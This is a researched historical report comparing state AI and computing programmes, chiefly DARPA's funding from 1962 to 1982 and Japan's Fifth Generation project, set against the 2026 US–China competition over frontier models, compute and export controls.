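# What past state programmes in AI and computing can teach today's competition between states

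## Which programmes are compared, and what are states competing over?

Since the 1960s, several governments have run programmes to lead the world in computing and artificial intelligence (AI). The US Defense Department paid for much of the early research. Between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, Japan, Britain, the European Community and the United States all launched large projects in chips, computers and AI, several of them in response to one another. Governments also tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and have tried to keep it from China since 2022.

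What states compete over has changed over that time. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the US government mainly wanted to avoid being surprised again by an enemy's technology. By 1980 the concern was commercial, over which country's firms would sell the world its computers and its DRAM, the standard type of memory chip. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck combined the two concerns in a 1983 book. They argued that Japan meant to build a "knowledge industry" on AI and so become the dominant industrial power, and that an American response was essential to national defence. Today governments compete over frontier models, meaning the most capable current AI models, and over compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run them. China has had an official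 plan since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

### Four things a state can do

A state can pay for research. A firm that discovers something seldom keeps all the gain, because competitors read the papers and hire away the staff, so firms left to themselves do less research than would be worthwhile for the country as a whole. Public money makes up some of the shortfall. It may go to universities, company laboratories, or a research consortium, in which competing firms do research together.

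A state can support a new technology by buying it. A new kind of chip starts out expensive and unreliable, so few private customers want it. An air force that needs the chip for a missile will pay the high early price, and the makers learn to produce it cheaply by producing a lot of it. American military and space orders did this for integrated circuits in the early 1960s.

A state can support or protect its firms with subsidies, cheap loans, tax relief, or import tariffs and quotas. It hopes this will give domestic producers time to catch up. Some never do, and taxpayers and customers pay for the support in the meantime. Such measures, along with research funding and public purchases, are usually called industrial policy when they aim to strengthen chosen industries.

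Finally, a state can deny the technology to rivals through export controls, which are legal restrictions on selling or transferring goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers. These controls add nothing to the state's own abilities. They can only help by slowing rivals, and that depends on whether the rivals can buy the technology elsewhere, make it themselves, or get access to it indirectly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a US rule meant to limit one kind of indirect access. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, without importing them. The rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences in order to limit how much computing power they can get this way.

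Private firms can also refuse access to their technology. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, now try to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers that their models give.

### The programmes

Most of the large programmes combined two or more of these tools. In order of starting date:

| Programme | Country | Years | Aim | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
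| DARPA's AI funding | United States | from 1962 | Computers that people could work with directly, and machines able to reason | Research money, mostly for a few universities |
| VLSI Project | Japan | 1976–1980 | Methods for making much denser chips | Shared research among rival firms, with state money |
| Fifth Generation project | Japan | 1982–1992 | Parallel computers that reason by logic | State-funded research at a central institute |
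| Strategic Computing | United States | 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence, with military applications | Research money and defence contracts |
| Alvey Programme | Britain | 1984–1990 | A stronger British information technology industry | Shared research between firms and universities |
| ESPRIT | European Community | 1984–1998 | European firms able to compete with American and Japanese ones | Shared research across borders |
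| SEMATECH | United States | 1987–1996, the period of federal support | Recovery of American chip manufacturing | Research consortium, with defence money |
| Chip controls on China | United States, with some allies | from 2022 | Keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China | Export control |

DARPA, called ARPA before 1972, is the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means packing a great many transistors onto one chip. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran both the VLSI Project and the Fifth Generation project.

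Garvey gives figures of $500 million for the Fifth Generation project, $1 billion for Strategic Computing over its decade, $500 million for Alvey and $1.5 billion for the first five years of ESPRIT. The figures are not directly comparable, because companies provided a large share of the Alvey and ESPRIT money.

### Rules then, training now

In the 1980s, "AI" meant a different kind of machine than it does today. Commercial hopes then rested on the expert system, a program that applies many hand-written rules taken from human specialists. A medical one might contain the rule that if bacteria are round, grow in chains and take up a certain stain, they are probably streptococci. Programmers interviewed doctors, wrote down several hundred such rules, and added a procedure that chained them together to reach a diagnosis. Feigenbaum had championed this approach after his teachers' search for a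 general problem-solving program ran into trouble.

MITI's researchers chose a related method called logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer deduces answers. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can deduce that Ann is Carl's grandmother. A useful system would need enormous numbers of such deductions, so the Japanese plan called for parallel computers, which have many processors working at once.

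Both methods relied on people to supply the knowledge. Each rule took a specialist's time to write, rules conflicted as their number grew, and much of what an expert does is hard to put into a rule. A faster computer only ran the existing rules more quickly.

Today's AI models get their abilities from training. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. They feed it text, and the network guesses the next word of each passage. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights so that the guess would have been slightly better. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, although nobody wrote these as rules. In further training, the network attempts tasks, its attempts are graded, and the weights are adjusted again.

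The scarce input in AI has changed with the method. In 1985 it was the time of specialists and of the programmers who interviewed them. Now it is data and, above all, compute. For example, Z.AI, a Chinese developer, designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to the Business Times. Only a few companies can make the chips that provide compute, so a government may be able to withhold it from a rival, which it could hardly do with specialists' knowledge, such as a doctor's rules of thumb.

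### How things stand in December 2026

American companies make the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one composite index of tests in mid-November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

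Chinese developers are strongest in open-weight models, whose trained weights are published so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Estimates of how far the best of them trail proprietary models vary a good deal depending on who does the measuring. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, because a lag defined this way increases by a day every day until the next release. Raschka notes that the proprietary laboratories may have reached the same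 scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months for open-weight models from all countries since January 2026. The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied about two months. CAISI included tests that are not public and fixed its list before seeing any results. CAISI is a US agency judging a Chinese product, but a private firm has since found something similar. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October to rely mostly on private data, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. The firm changed the mix of tasks at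 the same time, so secrecy may not explain all of the difference. Still, developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, more easily than to one they have not seen. Three months looks like the low end of a range that runs to about eight.

A lead on such indices shows better performance on tests, which is narrower than usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two ranked highest on its capability scale. The best model will not necessarily be the most widely used, either. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) argues that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The two countries' industries also differ in structure.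 In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese firms.

In the United States, the money for AI comes overwhelmingly from private companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five technology firms planned to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. This is close to a reversal, since by Garvey's account ARPA was the main funder of American AI research from the late 1950s until the second boom collapsed around 1990. China's split between state and private funding is harder to establish. Much of the state's money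 there passes through guidance funds, investment funds that the government sets up and steers, and The Next Web (2026) notes that databases of private capital do not capture them.

### What would count as success?

People who call one of these programmes a success or a failure usually have a particular measure in mind but seldom name it. Five measures are in common use.

One way to judge a programme is by whether it met its stated goals. This test is the easiest to apply when officials wrote down something checkable, such as a chip of a given density by a given year. But officials and researchers write goals partly to win budgets, so a programme may miss an inflated target and still do good work, or hit a modest one that hardly mattered.

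A second way to judge a programme is by the methods, software and published results it leaves behind, and by the graduates it trained who go on to other work. Their value can take twenty years to become clear, and by then many other causes have affected the outcome. Market share, the portion of world sales that a country's firms win, can be measured much sooner, but it also depends on exchange rates, the cost of capital and good management, none of which a research programme controls.

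Another of the five is diffusion, or use across the economy, meaning how many firms and offices take up a technology, no matter who invented it. A country can do well at this with foreign products. The last is military use, meaning whether armed forces ended up with equipment that worked and that they kept using.

For each of these, it is also hard to know what would have happened without the programme. Firms whose sales rose after a subsidy might have done just as well anyway.

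The Fifth Generation project failed on market share, because no computer industry grew out of its machines. It did better on knowledge, because its researchers contributed a good deal to concurrent logic programming, in which many deductions run at the same time. Whether market share was a fair test depends on what MITI wanted, and historians disagree about that. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry, while Garvey describes a basic-research project with no plans for commercial products. Donahue adds that American researchers who visited Japan looked for the concerns of their own field, did not find them, and failed to see that the Japanese had other objectives. Garvey objects that the American computing community pronounced the Japanese project a failure but did not judge any of the Western programmes by the same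 standard. One participant at a Strategic Computing conference already considered that programme a success because "We've got the money."

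## Why did DARPA's support for AI rise and fall from 1962 to 1982?

For about a decade, DARPA funded AI with hardly any stated goals that critics could check. In 1962 the agency set up its Information Processing Techniques Office to speed up the development of computers. It hired J. C. R. Licklider to run the office, an experimental psychologist who had worked on air defence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Licklider wanted computers that responded to their users immediately, and he thought military command would eventually depend on AI. Over the next twenty years the office turned AI into a large university field, then pressed it for military results, and then began to increase funding for open-ended work again.

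### A small office with a free hand

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how the office worked. DARPA commissioned the history but stopped paying for it before it was finished, so it is neither official nor hostile. The office had a director, a few programme managers and two or three support staff, and it left contract paperwork to others. A manager could approve a proposal within weeks, sometimes days, while other agencies took months or years. The managers came from the laboratories they funded and usually went back after a few years. They expected most projects to fail and a few to make up for the rest.

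The office built up eight university "centres of excellence" but gave most of the money to a few institutions, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. At least three of the centres held generous three-year contracts. Project MAC, MIT's work on time-sharing (letting many people use one computer at once), spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group told the agency its plans only "in sort of general terms" and, once the money arrived, "did what we thought was right with it."

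The office was close to the researchers it funded. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman set out three objections: a democratic government gave most of the funding to a few places, the ways of thinking at those places could crowd out other ideas, and the office recruited from the same circle that it funded. But they also found that most computer scientists outside that circle thought the results were worth the money. Time-sharing, computer graphics and the network that led to the internet all came out of this office. AI took longer to produce useful results, though its tools spread. The National Research Council credits LISP, a programming language that AI researchers wrote for handling symbols, with influencing many later languages, including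 Java.

Because handshake funding had never required researchers to report progress, they later had little to show officials who did not already trust them.

### Congress asks for military uses

By the end of the 1960s, many in Congress blamed the Defense Department for the war in Vietnam and wanted to shrink its influence over universities. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield attached an amendment to the 1970 defence spending law that allowed the department to fund only research with a direct and apparent use in a specific military function. Mansfield thought basic research belonged with civilian agencies, above all the National Science Foundation.

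Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the rules it had rewritten to comply. Congress had also shown what it would ask about at the next budget hearing. Lawrence Roberts, who then ran the computing office, recalled that he had to produce much more paperwork and add development work to get a mix he could defend. He said the submissions on AI stressed "the possible impact" and left out the theory. In 1972 Congress added the word "Defense" to the agency's name to emphasise that its work should serve defence.

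The office's budget shifted from what the Pentagon calls "research", which covers basic work, to "exploratory development", which takes an idea towards an application. Roland and Shiman report that research made up all of the office's budget in the 1960s, about 60 per cent by the early 1970s, and 42 per cent in the 1980 budget. Most of this change came before George Heilmeier became DARPA's director, though AI researchers usually blame him for it. Some of it may have been a change of label, since Roberts was openly describing the same work in more practical terms.

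Money was also getting tighter across the agency. DARPA's funding, after allowing for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976.

### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had worked on liquid crystal displays at the electronics company RCA, became director at the start of 1975. He put a fixed set of questions to every proposal. In Roland and Shiman's version there are six:

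- Where does current practice fall short?
- How far has the technology come?
- What does the proposal add that is new?
- How would anyone measure success?
- Which milestones, or "mid-term" exams, will the project face along the way?
- What will show the director that the work is moving forward?

A good basic-research project could answer all of these questions. Heilmeier's own version, in an interview for DARPA (2007), is harder on basic research because he also asked what difference complete success would make to national security. He asked about risk, cost and time as well. A team trying to get a computer to reason about everyday situations could say what was new in its approach but had no good answer about national security.

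He also read every funding order before signing it, which some of his predecessors had stopped doing. He recalled a delegation of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, which he called irresponsible. When people told him that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself.

Heilmeier had a strong case. The researchers were spending public money and, by his account, sending him neither interesting proposals nor reports that let him judge their progress. He had to defend the budget to a Congress inclined to move money from research to weapons systems. He also wanted to fund ideas from anywhere, even "Succotash College", which would have opened up the closed circle that critics of the early office complained about. He describes a moderate bargain in which researchers would work on some near-term military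 problems and DARPA would go on funding basic research. One group tried to identify Morse code operators by their touch on the key. Another tried to automate the reading of sonar traces, which a few Navy specialists could do by eye. Heilmeier thought both did reasonably well.

The researchers complained mainly about milestones. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes Les Earnest, of Stanford's AI laboratory, as saying "there's no way to schedule discoveries." That is a fair objection to dated deliverables in basic research, though laboratories should still report what they have learned. According to Telepolis, Newell saw two camps inside the agency. One treated applied projects as a way to keep money coming for basic research, and the other wanted only the products. He described Heilmeier's attitude as "what have you done for me lately?"

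### Did the speech programme meet its targets?

One AI programme had measurable targets before Heilmeier arrived. In 1971 Roberts decided to fund work on computers that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, proposed 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five.

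Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon, which produced the most successful system, Harpy. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, compares its results with the targets:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Errors of meaning | under 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Computing per second of speech | about 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |
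| Speakers | many | men and women, with stored sound patterns for each speaker |
| Subject | one restricted task | document retrieval |

Harpy got these results by doing much of the work in advance. Its designers compiled every sentence that their grammar allowed, with the pronunciation of each word, into a single network. When someone spoke, the program looked for the path through the network that best fitted the sounds. At each step it kept the best path and any that fitted nearly as well and dropped the rest, which is why it needed so little computing. But it could recognise only sentences already in the network, so it failed when a user phrased a request in a way the designers had not foreseen.

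Accounts differ on whether DARPA's speech programme met its goals. Reddy calls it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true "on time and within budget". Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut speech funding drastically when the research missed its benchmarks. According to the National Research Council, the Harpy system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA and the researchers disputed how the tests had been run.

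The quarrel was possible because nobody had settled the details of testing at the start. Vocabulary size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because even a system with 1,000 words has an easy choice at each step if the grammar lets only a few words follow each word. By Reddy's own figures, Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other system, got the meaning wrong 16 per cent of the time with a simple grammar and 26 per cent with a more complex one, using the same vocabulary. Neither result met the target. A third system, which two other contractors built together, never went through the tests.

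Reddy has the stronger argument about the written targets, even though he was judging his own team's work. But Roberts had wanted a system that officers could talk to freely, and the targets were a poor measure of that. He had reason to be disappointed, since Reddy conceded that Harpy's method took a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words, though Reddy thought the problem could be overcome.

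DARPA ended the programme without the second five years. IBM carried on with speech research, and DARPA returned to it in 1984, this time agreeing on the tests with the researchers beforehand. The idea that lasted was to use probabilities, such as how likely one word is to follow another. It came from Dragon, another Carnegie Mellon program, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974. Baker and his wife Janet later founded a company on this approach, and in 1997 the company sold a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Heilmeier said in his interview that he cared about what AI could do "now, not 20 years from now", but the speech programme took about 20 years to pay off.

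### What outside reviewers said about AI

In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for the field dried up. This happened three years before the Mansfield Amendment, so disappointing results could end a programme without political pressure from the Vietnam War.

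Britain's Science Research Council then asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI as a whole. He spent two months reading the literature and talking with researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) divided the field into three parts. He saw respectable, if disappointing, progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain, but much less in the work meant to connect them, which he called building robots and which included general problem-solving. Without that connection, he argued, AI was not a single field.

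Lighthill's main technical argument was about the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences a program must search as a problem takes more steps to solve. With ten choices at every step, a ten-step problem has ten billion possible sequences, and a computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill concluded that programs did well only when their authors built in much human knowledge about a narrow subject. He praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, drew a similar conclusion and based the case for expert systems on it.

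Lighthill also wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Four years later, Harpy weakened that claim by recognising speech with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, but it worked only within a narrow, carefully prepared subject, as one would expect from his argument.

Popular histories often blame James Lighthill's 1973 report for cuts to AI funding on both sides of the Atlantic. But *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, says that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh, and that it remains unclear whether or how the report led to cuts elsewhere. In the United States, the turn towards military relevance had started years before the report.

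### Why AI suffered more than networking

The years from about 1974 to 1980 are often called an AI winter, a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. Some of the causes lay within the field. In 1958 Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Neither happened in time. In an interview quoted by Garvey, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec said that researchers who had fallen short of one proposal felt unable to promise less in the next, "so they promised more." Other causes, unrelated to AI, were the war, the Mansfield Amendment, shrinking defence research budgets and a new director.

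Computer networking offers a rough way to separate the effect of outside pressure from that of AI's own record. It was funded by the same office, under the same laws and the same director, and it did well. Robert Kahn, who managed much of it and helped to design the protocols of the internet, had no trouble justifying his projects to Heilmeier because he could show working networks that the military was using. It may also have helped that the two men had been graduate students together at Princeton. Since the outside pressure was the same, AI's greater trouble probably came from its own record. Outside pressure better explains the timing. The ten years in Simon and Newell's predictions ended in 1968, but funding continued until Congress and then Heilmeier started asking what it had achieved.

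### What the cuts cost

Accounts differ on how deep the cuts went. Moravec remembered DARPA cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". The National Research Council found that AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much" after Roberts tightened the rules, although the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. The two accounts may partly describe different years. Heilmeier held the office's total budget flat, so inflation reduced its value, while applied work took a growing share. Cuts to some groups within a flat total would be consistent with both accounts.

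The field as a whole did not shrink. Membership of SIGART, the main American AI interest group, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. The same source argues that the elite laboratories felt the slowdown most and also wrote the memoirs. Membership is weak evidence of who had money for research, though, because joining a society costs little.

Some of the losses are easy to identify. The speech groups lost their second five years, and DARPA largely stayed out of speech research until 1984. SRI, a research institute in California, had built Shakey, a robot that planned its own movements. Shakey's planning methods outlasted the project, but the project was heavily criticised once DARPA's expectations changed. Licklider, who had returned to run the office in 1974, left after clashing with Heilmeier, and DARPA had great difficulty finding a successor.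 The evidence about researchers who lost posts or students who chose another subject is mostly recollection.

The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computing research in the 1950s, half by 1965, a quarter when Heilmeier arrived and 15 per cent in 1979. Much of that decline reflects the growth of a computer industry with its own laboratories, so it does not measure the damage from DARPA's cuts. Roland and Shiman argue that companies paid for a different kind of research, and that the long-term health of the field depended on the kind the government funded.

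Kahn shared that view. When Robert Fossum, Heilmeier's successor, asked him to direct the computing office in 1979, Kahn said he would do so only if the office's budget grew, and Fossum agreed. Kahn wanted above all to restore basic research. He thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances, and that universities needed steady money to train the next generation of researchers. By 1982 the budget had risen from its 1979 low to $82 million. MITI's announcement of the Fifth Generation project in October 1981 gave Kahn another argument for asking for more money.

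## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project try to build, and what came of it?

MITI announced the Fifth Generation project in October 1981, aiming to build a computer with about a thousand processors that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Engineers counted computer generations by their parts, with vacuum tubes in the first, transistors in the second, integrated circuits in the third and very dense chips in the coming fourth. MITI's fifth generation would also compute in a different way. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen on the project over eleven years. The researchers built their machines and reached the planned range of speeds, but computer makers saw no market for the results, and people still disagree about whether the project failed.

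### Why MITI stopped trying to catch up

For most of the 1960s and 1970s, MITI's computer projects helped Japanese firms close the gap with IBM, with mixed results. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes one that began in 1966, in which Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC tried and failed to create a common programming language for their incompatible computers. Hitachi and Fujitsu decided to make their machines compatible with IBM's, which gave them a standard that IBM controlled.

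By 1979 Japanese computers were about as advanced as any abroad, and MITI had to decide on a new purpose for its projects. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders, who recalls a debate about moving from industrial catch-up to riskier, original work that would contribute to science worldwide. Foreign critics were also accusing Japan of living off other countries' research.

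A MITI committee met well over a hundred times from 1979 to 1981 to choose the project's subject. It considered computers that reason, supercomputers for scientific calculation, large databases, and workstations (powerful single-user desktop computers). It chose a machine that would combine reasoning with parallel processing, and it deliberately departed from IBM's designs.

The planners had several motives, which is one reason people later disagreed about whether the project had succeeded. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, told Creative Computing (1984) that he was not looking for early spin-offs, because companies could pursue short-term benefits themselves and "you don't need a national cooperative project" for those. But planners quoted in the same issue also hoped that original technology would give Japan "bargaining power" and said that a rich country had a duty to invest in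 such fields.

### An institute staffed on loan

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982 to run the project. Its members were the big computer manufacturers and other electronics firms. Japanese engineers usually stayed with one company for their whole career, so a new institute could not easily hire experienced researchers. ICOT instead borrowed them from its member firms, typically for about three years.

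The institute stayed small, with 40 to 100 researchers. Most people on the project worked at the companies, under contract. According to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994), there were 90 ICOT members and 500 company staff in 1991, and 40 ICOT members and 50 company staff two years later.

Lending researchers to ICOT spread research experience through the companies, but also made it hard to keep a team together. By the final stage, many researchers had been at ICOT for four or five years, longer than their employers normally allowed. Just as ICOT was planning how to pass on its results, it had to send many of them back and ask the companies for younger replacements.

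### Two facts, a rule and a question

The technical bet was on logic programming. A small program in Prolog, the logic language that ICOT started with, looks like this:

```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, carl).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

?- grandparent(ann, Who).
```

The first two lines are facts, and the third is the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. In the rule, `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capitalised words stand for anyone. The last line is a query to find Ann's grandchildren.

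The computer works backwards from the query in three steps:

1. It matches the query with the rule, which sets X to Ann and leaves two smaller questions: who is Ann's child Y, and who is Y's child?
2. It matches the first of these with the first fact, so Y is Ben.
3. It matches the second with the second fact, so the answer is Carl.

Each step, in which the computer matches a question with a fact or a rule, counts as one logical inference. The project measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. ICOT's first machine ran at 35,000 LIPS, so it could have answered this query nearly 12,000 times a second. But a program that plans a factory's schedule or proves a theorem may have to explore millions of possible chains of steps. The committee asked for between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS.

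### From knowledge down to hardware

Kazunori Ueda joined ICOT as a young researcher and designed the core of its main language. In his talk *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"), Ueda (2018) described the project as an effort to fill the gap between parallel hardware at the bottom and knowledge processing at the top, meaning programs that translate, diagnose or give legal advice. When the project began, nobody knew what should go between them, and logic programming was ICOT's working hypothesis.

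Logic programming looked promising for both expert systems and parallel hardware. Its facts and rules resemble the way specialists state what they know, so an expert system's rules fit easily into a logic program. Logic also does not fix the order of the work, so several processors can share it. An ordinary program is a list of commands that the computer must carry out in sequence, with a single processor fetching each command and each piece of data from memory in turn. In a logic program, if a person has five children, five processors can each check one of them. If a rule has two independent conditions, two processors can work on them at the same time.

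ICOT began by designing a programming language, then worked down towards the hardware and up towards the applications. Ringwood, in *Metalogic machines*, calls this the "middle-out" strategy and considers it better than working only up from the hardware or only down from the applications. ICOT planned a series of "kernel languages", so called because engineers would build the machines to run them and programmers would write everything else in them. KL0 was close to Prolog and ran on one processor, KL1 was for parallel machines, and KL2 was for representing knowledge.

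However, parallel hardware helps only with problems that have many branches to explore independently. In the family example, the computer cannot look for Ben's child until it has identified Ben, so a thousand processors would answer that query no faster than one.

### Why the parallel language gave up search

Prolog searches for answers without the programmer having to specify how. Suppose Ann also has a childless daughter, Eve, and the fact about Eve comes first in the program. Prolog tries Eve, finds no children, goes back to where it chose her, and tries Ben instead. Researchers call this "don't know" choice because nobody knows in advance which branch leads to an answer, so the language must be able to try them all. Diagnosis, planning and theorem proving all involve this kind of search, and AI researchers liked logic programming largely because the search was built in.

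But Prolog had no good way to describe processes that run at the same time and exchange messages, and ICOT wanted to write everything in KL1, including the operating system. A task group began designing KL1 in April 1983. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro read its draft requirements and commented, "Too many good features." The group then looked for the fewest additions that would turn a logic language into one for parallel processes. In December 1984, Ueda proposed Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). A Horn clause is a rule with a single conclusion, like the grandparent rule. GHC needed hardly any new notation, the hardware designers liked it, and ICOT built KL1 on it.

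Every rule in GHC has a guard, the part before a vertical bar, which only tests whether the rule applies. *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (Ueda, 1989) explains that the program then commits to one rule that passes the test and permanently drops the alternatives. In GHC the two facts about Ann's children would become two rules, one giving Eve as the answer and the other Ben. Both pass the test, so the program may take either. If it takes Eve, it finds no rule for Eve's children, gets stuck and never reaches Carl. This is "don't care" choice, which is safe only if the programmer has made sure that any rule that applies will work.

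Many people explained the sacrifice by the difficulty of undoing a choice after many processors have exchanged messages that depend on it. Ueda thought there was a more basic reason. Once a program has printed a page or replied to a user, it cannot undo that action and try another branch. An operating system does such things all the time, so the language it is written in has to commit to its choices.

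Programmers could still search in KL1, but they had to write the search themselves, for example by listing all of Ann's children and starting a process for each. Ueda also worked out how to convert some search programs automatically. ICOT had hoped for one layer but needed two, and Ueda's diagram of the finished project shows ordinary logic programming above the concurrent kind. In his later essay *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*, Ueda admits that many people saw little connection between the two.

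Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, advised ICOT to bring "don't know" search back into KL1 in a contained form. This suggests that KL1 still lacked something AI programmers needed. But the language worked well for writing an operating system, the job that had forced ICOT to drop this kind of search. ICOT's programmers wrote the first version of the system, 44,000 lines of KL1, in half a year.

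### What ICOT built, and how fast it ran

ICOT developed basic methods from 1982 to 1984, built parts of the system from 1985 to 1988, and put together the full prototype from 1989. MITI had planned three years for this last stage and then added a fourth, mainly for evaluation and improvements.

Researchers first needed a computer on which to write logic programs at all. ICOT's designers, Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues, in *The Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI)*, describe the PSI as a workbench for producing the project's software. ICOT made about 100 of the first model and 300 of the second. It then connected 64 processors of the second type to form the Multi-PSI, and finally designed several kinds of Parallel Inference Machine (PIM). Ueda's talk gives these speeds:

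| Machine | Date | Processors | Language | Speed in LIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | KL0 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | KL0 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | KL1 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | KL1 | 200 million |
| Target for the final prototype | set by 1981 | about 1,000 | | 100 million to 1 billion |

The move to parallel computing reduced performance at first. The Multi-PSI, running KL1, reached only about a quarter of the roughly 21 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) that 64 PSI-II processors would have managed running separately in KL0.

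The final speed was near the bottom of the target range, whose upper end was ten times its lower end. An evaluation discussed below put the measured performance at 150 million LIPS, while Ueda put it at 200 million. The largest machine, the PIM/p, had 512 processors according to ICOT, so the project did not build a single machine with 1,000. Uchida's figure of "about 1000" appears to add several machines together.

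LIPS count small steps, and a machine can take many of them without solving anything useful. Theorem proving was a better test, because a prover has to explore a huge number of branches of unpredictable length. ICOT's prover, MGTP, ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. Researchers used it to settle open problems in a branch of algebra. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, notes that one of these problems took three hours on 256 processors and would have taken a month on one, which is consistent with the 220-fold speed-up. Uchida claims that ICOT was probably the first to get speed-ups nearly proportional to the number of processors on major AI programs.

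### What it cost

Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the project's total funding as 54.15 billion yen ($416.54 million). Furukawa's breakdown agrees to within rounding, with about 8 billion yen for the first stage, 22 billion for the second, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991, and 3.6 billion for 1992. All of it came from MITI, which had to negotiate each year's amount with the Ministry of Finance.

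Popular accounts give very different sums for the project's cost, and the exchange rate explains many of the differences. Ishikawa's dollar figure assumes 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the same budget would be worth about $217 million. At the 1993 rate of about 110 yen, it would be worth about $490 million, close to Garvey's figure of $500 million. None of these figures is wrong, but the choice of year can make the project look twice as expensive in a comparison with an American programme.

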